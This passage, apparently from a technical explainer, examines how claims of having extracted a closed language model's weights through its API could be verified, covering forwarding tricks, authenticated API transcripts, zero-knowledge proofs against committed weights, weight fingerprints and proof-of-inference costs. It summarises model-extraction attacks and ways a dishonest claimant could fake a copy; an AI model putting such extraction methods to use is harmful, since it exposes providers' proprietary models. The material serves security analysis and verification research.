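Finlayson and colleagues describe how a cheat could also use saved answers, by collecting genuine outputs and stringing them together so that the most likely tokens spell out a chosen text. A provider could expose this with a database of everything its model has returned, though this might be too expensive to maintain. A model's probabilities also contain a lot of information about the text before them, so a program that reconstructs this text could reveal that the pieces don't belong together.

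The most direct way to prevent forwarding is to run the copy on a machine with no network connection while an examiner watches. If someone claims to have extracted the last layer, the verifier can keep the prompt secret and ask them to fill in missing scores, as described above. A cheat can't forward a prompt they don't know, but the scores may help them guess it, so the verifier should avoid short or common prompts.

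Changes to the real model can also expose forwarding. If the provider updates its model during a long demonstration and the claimant's "copy" changes within the same hour, the claimant is probably passing on the provider's answers. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, so a verifier could easily monitor both. If neither changes, the verifier learns nothing about forwarding.

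### How claims become uncheckable

These tests depend on an API that the provider can change or switch off. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* gives 28 September 2026 as the announced shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, one of the two models whose widths Carlini and colleagues withheld. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gives 23 October 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the version that Finlayson and colleagues measured. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point after which a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, so outsiders won't be able to repeat the measurement there to check the figure of 4,096.

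A check can become impossible long before the shutdown. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, and OpenAI had already removed another useful combination of features in 2023. A model can also change while keeping the same name. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company, for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across the 14 endpoints at Fireworks, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year.

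Several large providers still return some token probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, lists these limits:

| Provider | Most alternatives returned per token | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | Support varies by model |
| Google (Gemini) | 20 | None listed |
| DeepSeek | 20 | Some reasoning models may not return them |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | Supported models only |

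The restriction in OpenAI's row comes from its reference page, where OpenAI warns that support can differ, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports receiving log probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off.

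On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and all the available models from xAI. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down the main GPT-4.1 model on 14 January 2027.

Twenty probabilities per token are enough to compare a working copy with the original, but far too few for the column-space check, which needs more than 4,096 scores for a model of that width. Having so few also weakens the ellipse test, because with fewer scores than the hidden width, genuine outputs fall inside a projection of the ellipse instead of on its surface. According to Finlayson and colleagues, an output outside the projection must have come from a different model, but one inside it could be a forgery.

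### Preserving outputs that others can trust

If a model is due to be shut down, a verifier can record its outputs to a set of secret prompts while the API still works. After the shutdown, the verifier sends the prompts to the claimant, who can no longer forward them to the standard API. A claimant with a working copy can still produce the recorded outputs. The provider might continue to offer the model elsewhere, so the verifier should check for other ways to reach it.

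Other people need a reason to believe the recordings, because a saved web page or text file is easy to fake. TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, doesn't solve this problem. The user and the server share the keys that protect their messages, so the user could create a false record that looks just as valid as a real one.

The TLSNotary protocol adds a third party, the notary, to the connection. The user and the notary jointly perform the user's part of the encryption, so the user alone can't forge the server's replies. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains that the notary can sign the record without seeing its contents. The user can then hide private parts, such as a password, and show the rest to any number of verifiers.

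*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applies authenticated transcripts of this kind to language-model APIs to show that the operator of an AI agent has not tampered with the model's answers. The method would also suit recordings for an extraction test. The paper reports an overhead typically below 3× relative to direct API calls.

An authenticated transcript shows what the provider's server returned, but not which model produced the answer. Grigor and colleagues assume that the API behaves as specified and don't analyze collusion with it. The person making the recordings can also discard inconvenient ones. To limit this, the verifier could publish a commitment to the full list of prompts before making any recordings, and later account for every prompt on it. The notary also has to be independent of the claimant, since the two together could fake a transcript.

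For a last-layer claim, authenticated recordings can require many API calls. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues estimated that reconstructing one complete output vector from an API like gpt-3.5-turbo's took about 25,000 calls, or 133,000 if the answers varied between requests. The notary would have to take part in every call. However, the verifier needs only a few complete vectors, because a random W′ would leave about 99% of each one unexplained.

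Keeping the archive small also protects the provider. An archive with h independent complete vectors would span the column space, so publishing it would release the last layer in the form the 2024 attack recovered. Even a small archive has to stay secret until the claimant has committed to W′. To check a claimed working copy, the archive can be much larger and needs only the probabilities that the API normally returns. The verifier should use each prompt only once, because later claimants could memorise any answers that become public.

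## Zero-knowledge proofs against weights the provider has committed to

If a provider has published a commitment to its weights, a zero-knowledge proof can refer to those weights without revealing them. Anyone can check the proof years later, even if the provider has shut down its API, because the provider can't take back the commitment. But a claimant doesn't have all the information needed to make the proof.

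### What the proof has to establish

Let C be the provider's commitment to its projection layer W, made with a random string r. Let C′ be the claimant's commitment to the extracted matrix W′, made with r′. The prover has to show that they know W, r, W′, r′ and an alignment matrix G such that:

1. C opens to W with r, and C′ opens to W′ with r′.
2. W′ has at most h columns.
3. ‖W − W′ · G‖ ≤ ε · ‖W‖.

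The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so ε is the largest relative error that passes. Only C, C′, ε and the matrix sizes are public. The prover doesn't have to show that G is the best alignment, because a worse G only makes the third condition harder to meet.

The claimant has W′ and r′, while the provider has W and r. Neither has the whole witness.

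### Who can supply the witness

If the provider has published a plain hash of the weights file, with no random string, someone with an exact copy can make a different proof on their own. They prove the statement "I know a file with this hash", which has the same form as proving possession of a private key. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that produces a suitable hash by applying SHA-256 to a model's weights once at startup. The system refers to that hash in its later signed statements.

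The proof would take a lot of computation for a large file. At two bytes per weight, a layer of ada's probable size takes up 103 megabytes. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so it needs 1.6 million rounds, each of which takes tens of thousands of multiplications in an arithmetic circuit. A provider could reduce the computation by hashing the file in small pieces and publishing a single hash that covers all the piece hashes. The verifier would then ask for proofs about randomly chosen pieces. Someone missing 1% of the pieces would have a more than 99% chance of failing at least one of 500 such requests.

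A query attack can't produce the exact file. It recovers W · S for an unknown S, plus numerical error, and changing even one bit of a file gives an unrelated hash. A successful proof of this kind would therefore be evidence of a leak. Publishing a plain hash also creates a risk for the provider, because a thief could use it to show buyers that a stolen file is genuine.

A claimant with an approximate copy W′ can't on their own prove its distance to W. If they could make a convincing proof from W′ and C, anyone could test a guess at W by following the same procedure and checking whether the proof passed. C would then reveal which guesses were close, but a hiding commitment reveals nothing about its contents.

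It is sometimes possible to prove the distance to an unknown point. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that committed weights w are within ε of the best possible weights w*, which the prover never computes. The training data and the loss function, which measures the model's error, define w* without anyone having to find it. The slope of the loss is zero at w*. For suitable losses it grows at least in proportion to the distance from w*, so

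‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖slope at w‖ / λ

for a known constant λ. If the loss is (w − 3)², for instance, the slope is 2(w − 3) and λ is 2. At w = 3.1 the slope is 0.2, so w is at most 0.1 from the optimum.

This doesn't help the claimant, who has no access to the provider's training data. The method also requires a loss with a single lowest point, and ordinary training of a large language model doesn't use one. Tan and colleagues tested it on two simple kinds of classifier, logistic regression and support vector machines.

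The provider therefore has to take part. One option is secure two-party computation, in which the claimant and the provider run a joint calculation on encrypted or split data without seeing each other's input. They could use it to produce the proof together, each supplying half of the witness. Such methods can be very expensive when neither side trusts the other. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training an eight-layer image network this way could take up to 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000. Comparing two matrices takes much less work than training a network, but the computation would also have to open both commitments and construct a proof.

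The claimant can more simply send W′ and r′ to the provider privately. The provider then has the whole witness and can publish the proof itself. It learns little of value, since it already owns W, although the errors in W′ might give clues about the attack. If OpenAI had committed to ada's weights in advance, it could have published such a proof in 2024. Readers could then have checked the match themselves instead of relying on an error figure that nobody outside the company can reproduce.

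### A worked proof for a layer 1,024 wide

The following design is a proposal that combines standard techniques. It uses ada's width of 1,024 and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

1. The prover commits to G and to the remainder E = W − W′ · G. C and C′ are already public.
2. The verifier picks a vector x of 1,024 random numbers.
3. The prover shows in zero knowledge that E · x = W · x − W′ · (G · x).
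4. The prover shows in zero knowledge that the squared entries of E add up to at most ε² times those of W.

Computing W′ · G in full would take 50,257 × 1,024 × 1,024, or about 5.3 · 10¹⁰, multiplications. Step 3 avoids this with Freivalds' check, which only multiplies matrices by vectors. The products with E, W and W′ take 51,463,168 multiplications each, and the product with G takes 1,048,576. The total is about 1.6 · 10⁸, roughly 340 times fewer.

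The check works because a false equation almost never holds after both sides are multiplied by a random x. If E is wrong, at least one row of W − W′ · G − E contains a nonzero number. Suppose that row is (3, 5) and the proof does its arithmetic modulo 101, so that multiples of 101 count as zero. If the first entry of x is 10, the check passes only if 30 + 5x₂ is a multiple of 101. Of the 101 possible values of x₂, only 95 works. Shang and Chen (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* that, in general, a false row passes with probability 1/q when the arithmetic is modulo a prime q. Real proof systems often use primes with more than 70 digits, and those with smaller primes can repeat the check.

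The prover must commit to G and E before seeing x, because a prover who already knew x could choose an E whose mistakes cancel for that x. To let the public check the proof later, the prover can derive x by hashing all the commitments, so that changing any of them changes x.

Modular arithmetic also creates a problem in step 4, because the squares of large numbers can add up to a value close to zero. Modulo 101, for example, 10² + 1² equals zero. The prover must therefore also show that every entry of E lies within a small range, and that the entries of W, W′ and G are small enough for their products not to wrap around.

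Summing the squares of E and W adds about 10⁸ multiplications, for a total of 2.6 · 10⁸. A prover that could handle a million per second would need about four minutes, compared with 15 hours for computing W′ · G directly. The range checks and opening the commitments inside the proof would add to both figures.

The limit on columns matters even more here than in an open comparison. The verifier can't see W′ to count its columns, so the circuit has to enforce the limit. Without it, a claimant could reach a pass mark of 30% with about 45,700 columns of random numbers, whatever W is.

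But a limit of exactly h reveals h, which may be the secret the provider most wants to keep. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold two widths for this reason. The parties can instead agree on a generous public limit, such as 4,096, and fill the unused columns of both matrices with zeros. A random matrix with 4,096 columns still misses W by about 96%, so random guessing still fails. Step 3 then takes about four times as many multiplications. A higher limit also lets a dishonest claimant put several guesses side by side, such as the projection layers of four public models, so the provider should test the obvious public candidates too.

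The provider can use the same method to prove that W′ does not match, but it must also show that G is the best alignment, because a badly chosen G would make even a correct matrix look wrong. At the best G, the remainder E is perpendicular to every column of W′, so W′ᵀE = 0. Another random vector can test this, with a small allowance for rounding. A provider that denies a claim could then be asked to prove the denial. It could still refuse, but it couldn't prove a false denial against an honest commitment.

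### Proofs that two models differ only slightly

Shang and Chen developed a closely related tool called a Succinct Model Difference Proof. It lets someone who has fine-tuned a base model W₀ into W* prove that the change, Δ = W* − W₀, stays within an agreed limit. The limit can apply to the size of Δ, its rank (the number of independent directions it contains) or its number of nonzero entries.

A single prover knows both models, so the divided-witness problem doesn't arise. Shang and Chen also assume that the commitment to the base model is correct and public. Their proofs compare the matrices entry by entry, so a perfect extraction W · S would count as a huge drift. A claimant's proof would have to include G to correct this.

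Of their three limits, only the one on size suits an extracted layer, because extraction errors affect nearly every entry and every direction. To test the size of Δ, the prover gives each entry a random plus or minus sign and adds them up. They repeat this m times and prove that none of the totals exceeds a threshold. A standard inequality, in which P stands for probability, limits how large each total z can be:

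P( |z| > t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −t² / (2‖Δ‖²) )

Here ‖Δ‖ is the Frobenius norm. Shang and Chen then replace it with the spectral norm, the largest factor by which Δ can stretch any vector, on the grounds that the spectral norm is never larger. This doesn't follow, because a smaller norm makes the right-hand side smaller, and so makes the claim stronger than the inequality they started with.

The 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix is a counterexample. Its spectral norm is 1 because it doesn't stretch any vector, but its Frobenius norm is 32. The total z is a sum of 1,024 random signs, so |z| is typically around 32. With the spectral norm, the formula gives a probability of at most about 4 · 10⁻²² that |z| exceeds 10, but the real probability is about 73%. An honest prover whose drift met the stated limit would therefore fail the test.

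The proof that the test catches cheating also has a gap. It must show that a large drift often produces totals above the threshold, but the inequality only shows that large totals are rare. If only one entry changes, by six times the limit, every total is exactly six times the limit in size. For an allowed error probability of 2⁻³⁰, Shang and Chen's formula sets the threshold at more than 6.5 times the limit, so this drift always passes. They report that the test rejects drifts more than 10% over the limit with a failure probability below 2⁻³⁰, but the protocol as written can't do that.

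A simple change fixes both problems and suits extracted weights. The average of z² over many random choices of sign equals the squared Frobenius norm, from which the RMS error is calculated. With 200 totals, the estimate is typically within 10% of the true value, which is accurate enough to distinguish an extraction with an error of a few percent from a random matrix with an error of 99%. Additions require almost no proving work in many proof systems, so this method could replace about 50 million squarings of E's entries with 200, although the entries would still need range checks.

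Shang and Chen also argue that, for drift without any such structure, a non-interactive proof that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power must grow in proportion to the number of weights, n. But they let the verifier see both sets of weights, and such a verifier can count the differences without any proof. They also wrongly assume that two people who each hold one string must exchange about n bits to learn whether the strings differ in a certain number of places or in three times as many. If the alternatives are 10% and 30% of the places, comparing 200 places chosen at random almost always gives the answer. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't rule out a claimant's proof, since Shang and Chen note that it leaves room for short proofs that rely on cryptographic assumptions.

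Their measurements give a rough idea of what proofs about large models might cost:

| Proof | Size | Time to verify | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit, one layer | 20–40 KB | 14 ms | not given |
| All limits, model with 7 billion weights | 3.8 MB | 310 ms | 8.2 minutes |

The prototype ran on a single A100 graphics processor. For comparison, Shang and Chen estimate that a general-purpose proof of the same difference would take over 1 gigabyte. A repaired size test with an alignment step would have different resource requirements, but these figures suggest that a proof about one layer is feasible.

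### Public values that tolerate error

A provider that refuses to deal with claimants could still publish something that lets them check an approximate copy themselves. An ordinary commitment doesn't allow this, but cryptographers have designed error-tolerant versions, called fuzzy commitments and secure sketches, for secrets that vary slightly between readings, such as fingerprints and iris scans.

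Suppose the secret is the number 37 and the provider wants to accept anything within 4 of it. The provider picks a random multiple of 10, say 80, and publishes a hash of 80 together with the difference, 80 − 37 = 43. Someone who holds 39 adds 43 to get 82, rounds it to 80, and finds that its hash matches the published one. Someone who holds 50 gets 93, rounds it to 90 and fails. With a single number, anyone could try every multiple of 10, but with thousands of numbers there would be too many combinations to try.

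To apply this to a projection layer, the provider needs numbers that don't depend on S. One choice, which is a proposal here, is to use entries of the matrix

P = W · (Wᵀ · W)⁻¹ · Wᵀ

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. P projects any vector onto the column space, so replacing W with W · S leaves it unchanged. In the earlier toy model, the columns (2, 4, 6) and (1, 2, 3) both give a first row of (1/14, 2/14, 3/14). The claimant could compute P from W′, correct the errors using the published differences, and prove in zero knowledge that the result matches the hash.

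This convenience would seriously weaken the provider's security. Anyone can work out from the published difference of 43 that the secret ends in 7, and a scheme that tolerates larger errors reveals more digits. Worse, the person who held 39 can subtract 43 from 80 and learn that the secret is 37. Anyone with a good enough copy to pass could likewise use the published data to remove its errors. People could also test as many guesses as they liked, so the provider would no longer be protected by answering only once.

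Model fingerprints tolerate error in another way. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) aims to identify which base model a language model came from without publishing its weights. The researchers found that further training barely changes the overall direction of the weights, but that someone can disguise a copy by rearranging them. They therefore looked for quantities that stay the same when the weights are rearranged in this way.

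Attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, shows how this works. A change to its key matrix W_K can cancel a change to its query matrix W_Q, because only their product affects the output. HuRef therefore uses

M = X · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · Xᵀ

where X contains the input vectors of a selected set of rare tokens. A second quantity does the same for the other two attention matrices, and a third for the feed-forward layers. Multiplying by X on both sides also cancels any reordering of the coordinates. It cancels rotations too, provided that someone first multiplies the learned normalisation scales into the matrices.

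Zeng and colleagues found similarities between 91% and nearly 100% when they compared LLaMA-7B with ten models derived from it, but only between 0.03% and 3.2% when they compared it with four models of the same size with other origins. An encoder turns the quantities being compared into a list of numbers, and an image generator turns the list into a picture of a dog, so related models produce similar pictures. The model's owner commits to the weights and proves in zero knowledge that the picture comes from them.

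The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes HuRef alongside other fingerprints based on weights, including one that uses the spread of values in the attention matrices. In HuRef, the owner makes the proof. But a claimant with a full copy could compute the copy's fingerprint and prove that it came from the weights in C′. Anyone could then compare that fingerprint with the one the provider published. The two proofs would be separate, so nobody would need both sets of weights.

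The tolerance that makes this possible also makes a match weaker evidence. Vicuna, made by further training LLaMA-7B, is over 99% similar to it. If a commercial model were built on an open one, the open model would match its fingerprint too. Someone who has only the last layer can't compute HuRef's fingerprint, because it uses attention and feed-forward weights from earlier layers.

A dishonest claimant might also construct weights to fit a published fingerprint, which is easy if the fingerprint was made with the method in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026). The method takes a refusal vector, which captures how a model's internal state differs between harmful and harmless prompts, and compares it with a set of public random vectors. Each comparison produces one bit, depending on whether the two vectors point less or more than 90 degrees apart. Similar refusal vectors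 therefore give similar bits. A 3% error in the vector changes about 1% of the bits, while about half differ for an unrelated vector.

But with 256 public vectors, the bits impose only 256 conditions on a vector that may have thousands of entries. Anyone can find a vector that satisfies them all by solving 256 equations. Publishing more bits leaves fewer false solutions, but it also reveals more of the true vector.

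Choosing the random vectors after claimants have committed would close this gap. A provider could also publish 256 new bits each year, computed from P, with a proof that they match C. A claimant would prove that W′ gives nearly the same bits. If an unrelated vector matches each bit half the time, its chance of matching at least 90% of them is below one in 10⁴⁰. Different language models may agree on more than half the bits because they learn similar relations between words, so the pass mark should be based on tests on open models. The provider would have to publish on schedule but wouldn't have to answer individual claimants.

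### What ties the commitment to the model people use

All of these proofs need an honest commitment from the provider, and it is unclear whether any company with a closed model publishes one. Research designs often assume one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks a model's calculations against committed weights but assumes the commitment is correct. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for proving that a bank's lending model meets fairness rules, calls for a separate commitment to the weights. Its current implementation builds the weights into the proof circuit instead, so outsiders have no independent commitment to check.

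A commitment is honest if the API serves the committed model. *zkComposer* (2026) describes a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model for the one the customer chose. A provider could also cheat to defeat an extraction claim, by committing to a model it never serves and later producing a valid proof that W′ doesn't match that model.

A registrar could check the weights. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a publisher submits a model's architecture and weights to a trusted registrar before anyone uses the model. The registrar checks their structure and publishes an identifier and commitments. The design is for public models, so the registrar sees nothing secret. For a closed model, the registrar would hold a complete copy and, like an outside examiner, become a target for thieves.

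Proofs of training avoid showing the weights to anyone, although an early version, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), required a trusted verifier. In that scheme, the trainer keeps intermediate versions of the model, and the verifier reruns some of the steps between them. ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) uses zero-knowledge proofs instead. The provider commits to its training data and final weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. It can then answer later questions about the committed weights, each with its own proof. One such question could be whether the matrix in C′ matches the projection layer.

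Proofs of this kind currently take too much computation for large language models. In ZkAudit, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, though verifying the proof took about 10 milliseconds. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, used logistic regression on 4 gigabytes of data. Ordinary training took about a second, while the two timed phases of proof generation took about 70 minutes. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which normally includes its hidden width.

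Even a practical proof of training wouldn't show which model the API serves. A provider could train two models, prove that it trained both correctly, commit to one and serve the other. Changing the random seed is enough to produce a different model. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models that differed only in their seeds, and could reverse up to 13.4% of a reference model's confident predictions by choosing among them.

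To close this gap, the provider has to connect the commitment to actual answers. Garg and colleagues suggest that a verifier could ask for proof that a particular response came from the committed model. *zkComposer* notes that such proofs take much more computation than producing the answer. The signed statements in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* take less computation than these proofs. They link each output to the hash of the weights that secure hardware loaded at startup, but the verifier has to trust the hardware.

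If the claim concerns only the last layer, linking the committed weights to the API takes less computation, because only W matters. Another proposal is for a verifier to query the API anonymously, obtain a complete logit vector z, and then ask the provider to prove that it knows a vector y with W · y = z, up to rounding. The proof covers one matrix–vector product, or about 51 million multiplications for ada's probable size, and leaves out the rest of the network. A false W would almost certainly fail, because about 99% of z would lie outside its column space. The verifier has to send the query before requesting the proof and make it look ordinary, or the provider could route it to a decoy model whose weights it had committed to. Each published vector also reveals one dimension of the column space, so the provider should limit how many it proves. If the API returns only 20 scores per token,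 the provider would have to make an exception to release the complete vector.

The provider also needs a dated commitment for each version of the model it serves, because an honestly extracted layer may no longer match the weights after the whole network is retrained. It could link successive versions with a chain of difference proofs, which would show how the current model was derived from the one the claimant attacked. *ZKPROV* (2025) includes a proof that committed weight differences correctly describe the change from a base model to its fine-tuned version.

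### Why the order of the commitments matters

The provider must commit to its weights before it first sees W′. Otherwise, it could commit to W′ itself and prove a perfect match, or commit to random numbers and prove that nothing matches. Either proof would be valid but would provide no evidence about the served model.

The claimant's commitment must in turn come before any contact with the provider. Once the two have talked, an observer can't rule out that W′ came from the provider. An employee might have leaked the weights, or a helpful engineer might have returned the alignment matrix G or a series of exact error figures, from which the claimant could reconstruct much of W. The two sides might also have faked the attack together, since the provider could make a convincing W′ by mixing W's columns and adding noise. A commitment dated before the first contact rules out all of these explanations,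 unless the two had earlier contact that they kept secret.

An early commitment also protects the claimant. If the provider says that the submitted matrix was wrong, the claimant can show that it was the one they committed to in advance. The claimant should include their name and the exact model version in the committed data. Otherwise a rival could copy the published C′ and take credit when the provider proves that the matrix inside it matches.

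None of this shows when or how the extraction happened. Someone who bought leaked weights last year can commit to a disguised copy today, before contacting the provider, and the distance proof will pass. To support the claim that the weights came through the API, the claimant could also commit to the query records and answers, which the provider can later check against its logs.

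## Zero-knowledge proofs that a hidden copy behaves like the original

A claimant with a working copy can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the copy gave the answers attributed to it. The verifier buys the real model's answers from the API and compares them with the copy's. This works even if the provider has published no commitment and refuses to help.

### Commit first, then answer

The basic tool is a proof of inference, which researchers developed so that providers could show customers which model had answered them. Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, in *TeleSparse*, describe what it establishes. Given a public input X, a public output y and a network design f, the prover has some weights W for which y = f(X; W). The following protocol, a proposal, adapts the tool for a claimant:

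1. The claimant publishes a commitment to the copy's weights and states its design, its number format and its rule for choosing the next token.
2. The verifier picks new prompts at random and gets the real model's answers from the API.
3. The claimant runs the copy on the same prompts and proves, for each one, that the committed weights give the stated answer.
4. The verifier checks the proofs and counts how often the two models agree.

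If claimants did not have to commit to their weights first, they could choose weights to fit the answers. Suppose the real model computes x² + 3, and a cheat's fake copy multiplies x by a single weight w. For the prompt 3, the cheat gets the real answer, 12, from the API, sets w to 4, and truthfully proves that 4 × 3 = 12. A cheat who has already committed to w = 4 fails on the next prompt, 5, because the real answer is 28 and the copy gives 20. A large network can memorise thousands of answers, so a cheat who knew the prompts before committing could train the network to answer them correctly. In *Provable Watermark Extraction*, Bagad, Domb and colleagues commit to the weights of a watermark detector for the same reason.

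The commitment also stops a claimant from forwarding prompts to the API and presenting its answers as the copy's. Without the commitment, the verifier would have to isolate the copy from the network. A cheat can still query the API, but the proven calculation uses only the prompt and the committed weights as inputs, so the API's answers can't affect the result. The prompts therefore don't have to stay secret once the claimant has committed, and the verifier can publish them with the answers and proofs. Anyone can then repeat the comparison while the API still serves the model.

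*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the same order to a provider's claims. The provider publishes test results tied to a hash of its hidden weights, and users can later challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from those weights.

### Why the verifier must choose the inputs

Committing first doesn't help if the claimant also chooses the test inputs. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed this for a related dispute, in which an accuser says that someone else's model is a stolen copy of their own. The accuser gives a judge some inputs with unusual labels. The judge runs the suspect's model on these inputs and rules that it was stolen if enough of its labels match the accuser's.

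A dishonest accuser can win this test against an innocent suspect. The accuser trains a model on data similar to the suspect's, alters some images slightly until that model mislabels them, and commits to the images and their wrong labels. Such images, called adversarial examples, often fool independently trained models too, so the suspect's model can make the same mistakes when the judge tests it. The accuser can prepare all this before the suspect's model exists, so a timestamp on the commitment doesn't protect the suspect.

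One fingerprinting scheme tries to prevent false accusations by using only images that fool the accuser's model and copies of it, but not independent models. A dishonest accuser can ignore the second requirement and choose images that fool independent models too.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked five well-known ones. They used models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, and the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service. They report that, in realistic configurations, false claims succeeded against every scheme and model they tested. *FIT-Print* (2025) later attacked three fingerprinting methods in a similar way, which made independent models look about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

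A claimant who chose the prompts could use the same trick to make an unrelated model look like a copy, or pick easy questions that every good model answers identically. The verifier should also avoid public benchmarks. MMLU, a widely used one, has 14,042 test questions, so before committing, a cheat could buy the original model's answers to all of them and train a model to repeat them. Passages from texts published after the commitment would be safer.

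### A cheaper proof for the last layer

A claimant who has only the last layer doesn't need to prove a whole network's calculation. They commit to W′, the verifier obtains a fresh logit vector z, and the claimant proves that they know a vector y such that

|z − W′ · y| ≤ ε · |z|

This proof performs the column-space check without revealing W′. For a layer of ada's probable size, a prover that handles a million multiplications per second would need under a minute, plus the time to open the commitment inside the proof.

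One fresh vector z is strong evidence. If z's length is spread evenly across the 1,024 directions, a claimant missing only 10 of them would leave about 10% of that length unexplained and fail a 5% limit. As before, the proof must cap the number of columns in W′, and the claimant must commit before seeing z.

This version is also safer for the claimant than filling in missing scores, because even a dishonest verifier learns only whether z passes. The claimant should still limit the number of tests, since the answers for many carefully chosen vectors could reveal the space.

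The proof matches what the 2024 attack recovered. While OpenAI's API still let outsiders reconstruct complete logit vectors, they could have used the API to check a committed copy of ada's last layer without OpenAI's help.

### How many prompts a full copy needs

To test a full copy, the verifier has to decide how much disagreement to rule out. Suppose the copy's next token differs from the real model's on more than 1% of the prompts in the verifier's pool. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts all match is then below 0.99ⁿ. For this to be at most one in a million,

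n ≥ ln(10⁻⁶) / ln(0.99) ≈ 1,374.6

so the verifier needs 1,375 prompts. Ruling out 10% disagreement takes only 132, while ruling out 0.1% takes 13,809. In the definition of functional equivalence, these percentages are values of δ. They apply only to prompts like those in the pool, so the test could easily miss a hidden trigger phrase.

The parties could do without a trusted verifier by generating the prompts from a hash of the commitment. But a dishonest claimant could then commit repeatedly, using a new random string each time, until the hash produced favourable prompts. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) allows for up to 2⁶⁴ such attempts in a system for checking providers. The same allowance would raise the number of prompts here from 1,375 to 5,789. A public random number drawn after the claimant commits, such as a lottery result, would prevent these retries.

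### What the proofs cost

Proofs for large language models have become much faster in two years. Solberg (2026) compares several systems in *Sable*. zkLLM, published in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured 388 seconds and a proof of only 183 kilobytes for the version with 7 billion weights.

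In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it developed with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The test above needs a proof of the model's top choice for the next token after a given text, and Solberg notes that each FlashProve proof checks one such token under the default settings.

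The table also includes zkGPT, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, and zkPyTorch, by Polyhedra (2025). Polyhedra claims that zkPyTorch takes about 150 seconds per token on a single processor core. The last column assumes that one machine makes 1,375 proofs one after another.

| System | Model and number of weights | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | 1,375 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | A100 GPU | 803 s | 183 kB (7-billion version) | 13 days |
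| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | — | 8 hours |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion | one CPU core | 150 s | — | 2.4 days |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 1.5 days |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | H100 GPU | 223 s for 24 prompts | 18.8 MB | 3.6 hours |

The rows are only roughly comparable because input lengths range from 1,024 tokens for FlashProve to 4,096 for Sable. Comparing systems on the same model is fairer. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's own account, that the earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Maverick. At that speed, proving 1,375 prompts of similar length would take more than two years.

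FlashProve also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but only once. The 1,375 proofs would add up to about 26 gigabytes. Checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread, so it's faster to check 24 at a time, one per thread, if the verifier has enough memory. All of them would then take about 20 minutes. The prompts don't depend on one another, so a claimant with several graphics processors can divide the prompts among them. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work further by proving each layer separately, with proofs of a few kilobytes each.

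Cost is therefore no longer a claimant's main obstacle, but these systems have other limits. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but, as Infobae reports, not the architecture, so a claimant who used it would publish details that the provider may consider secret, such as the hidden width. FlashProve also works only for mixtures of experts and for texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and Anthropic warns that proving time might reveal something about the weights.

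### Why genuine weights could fail

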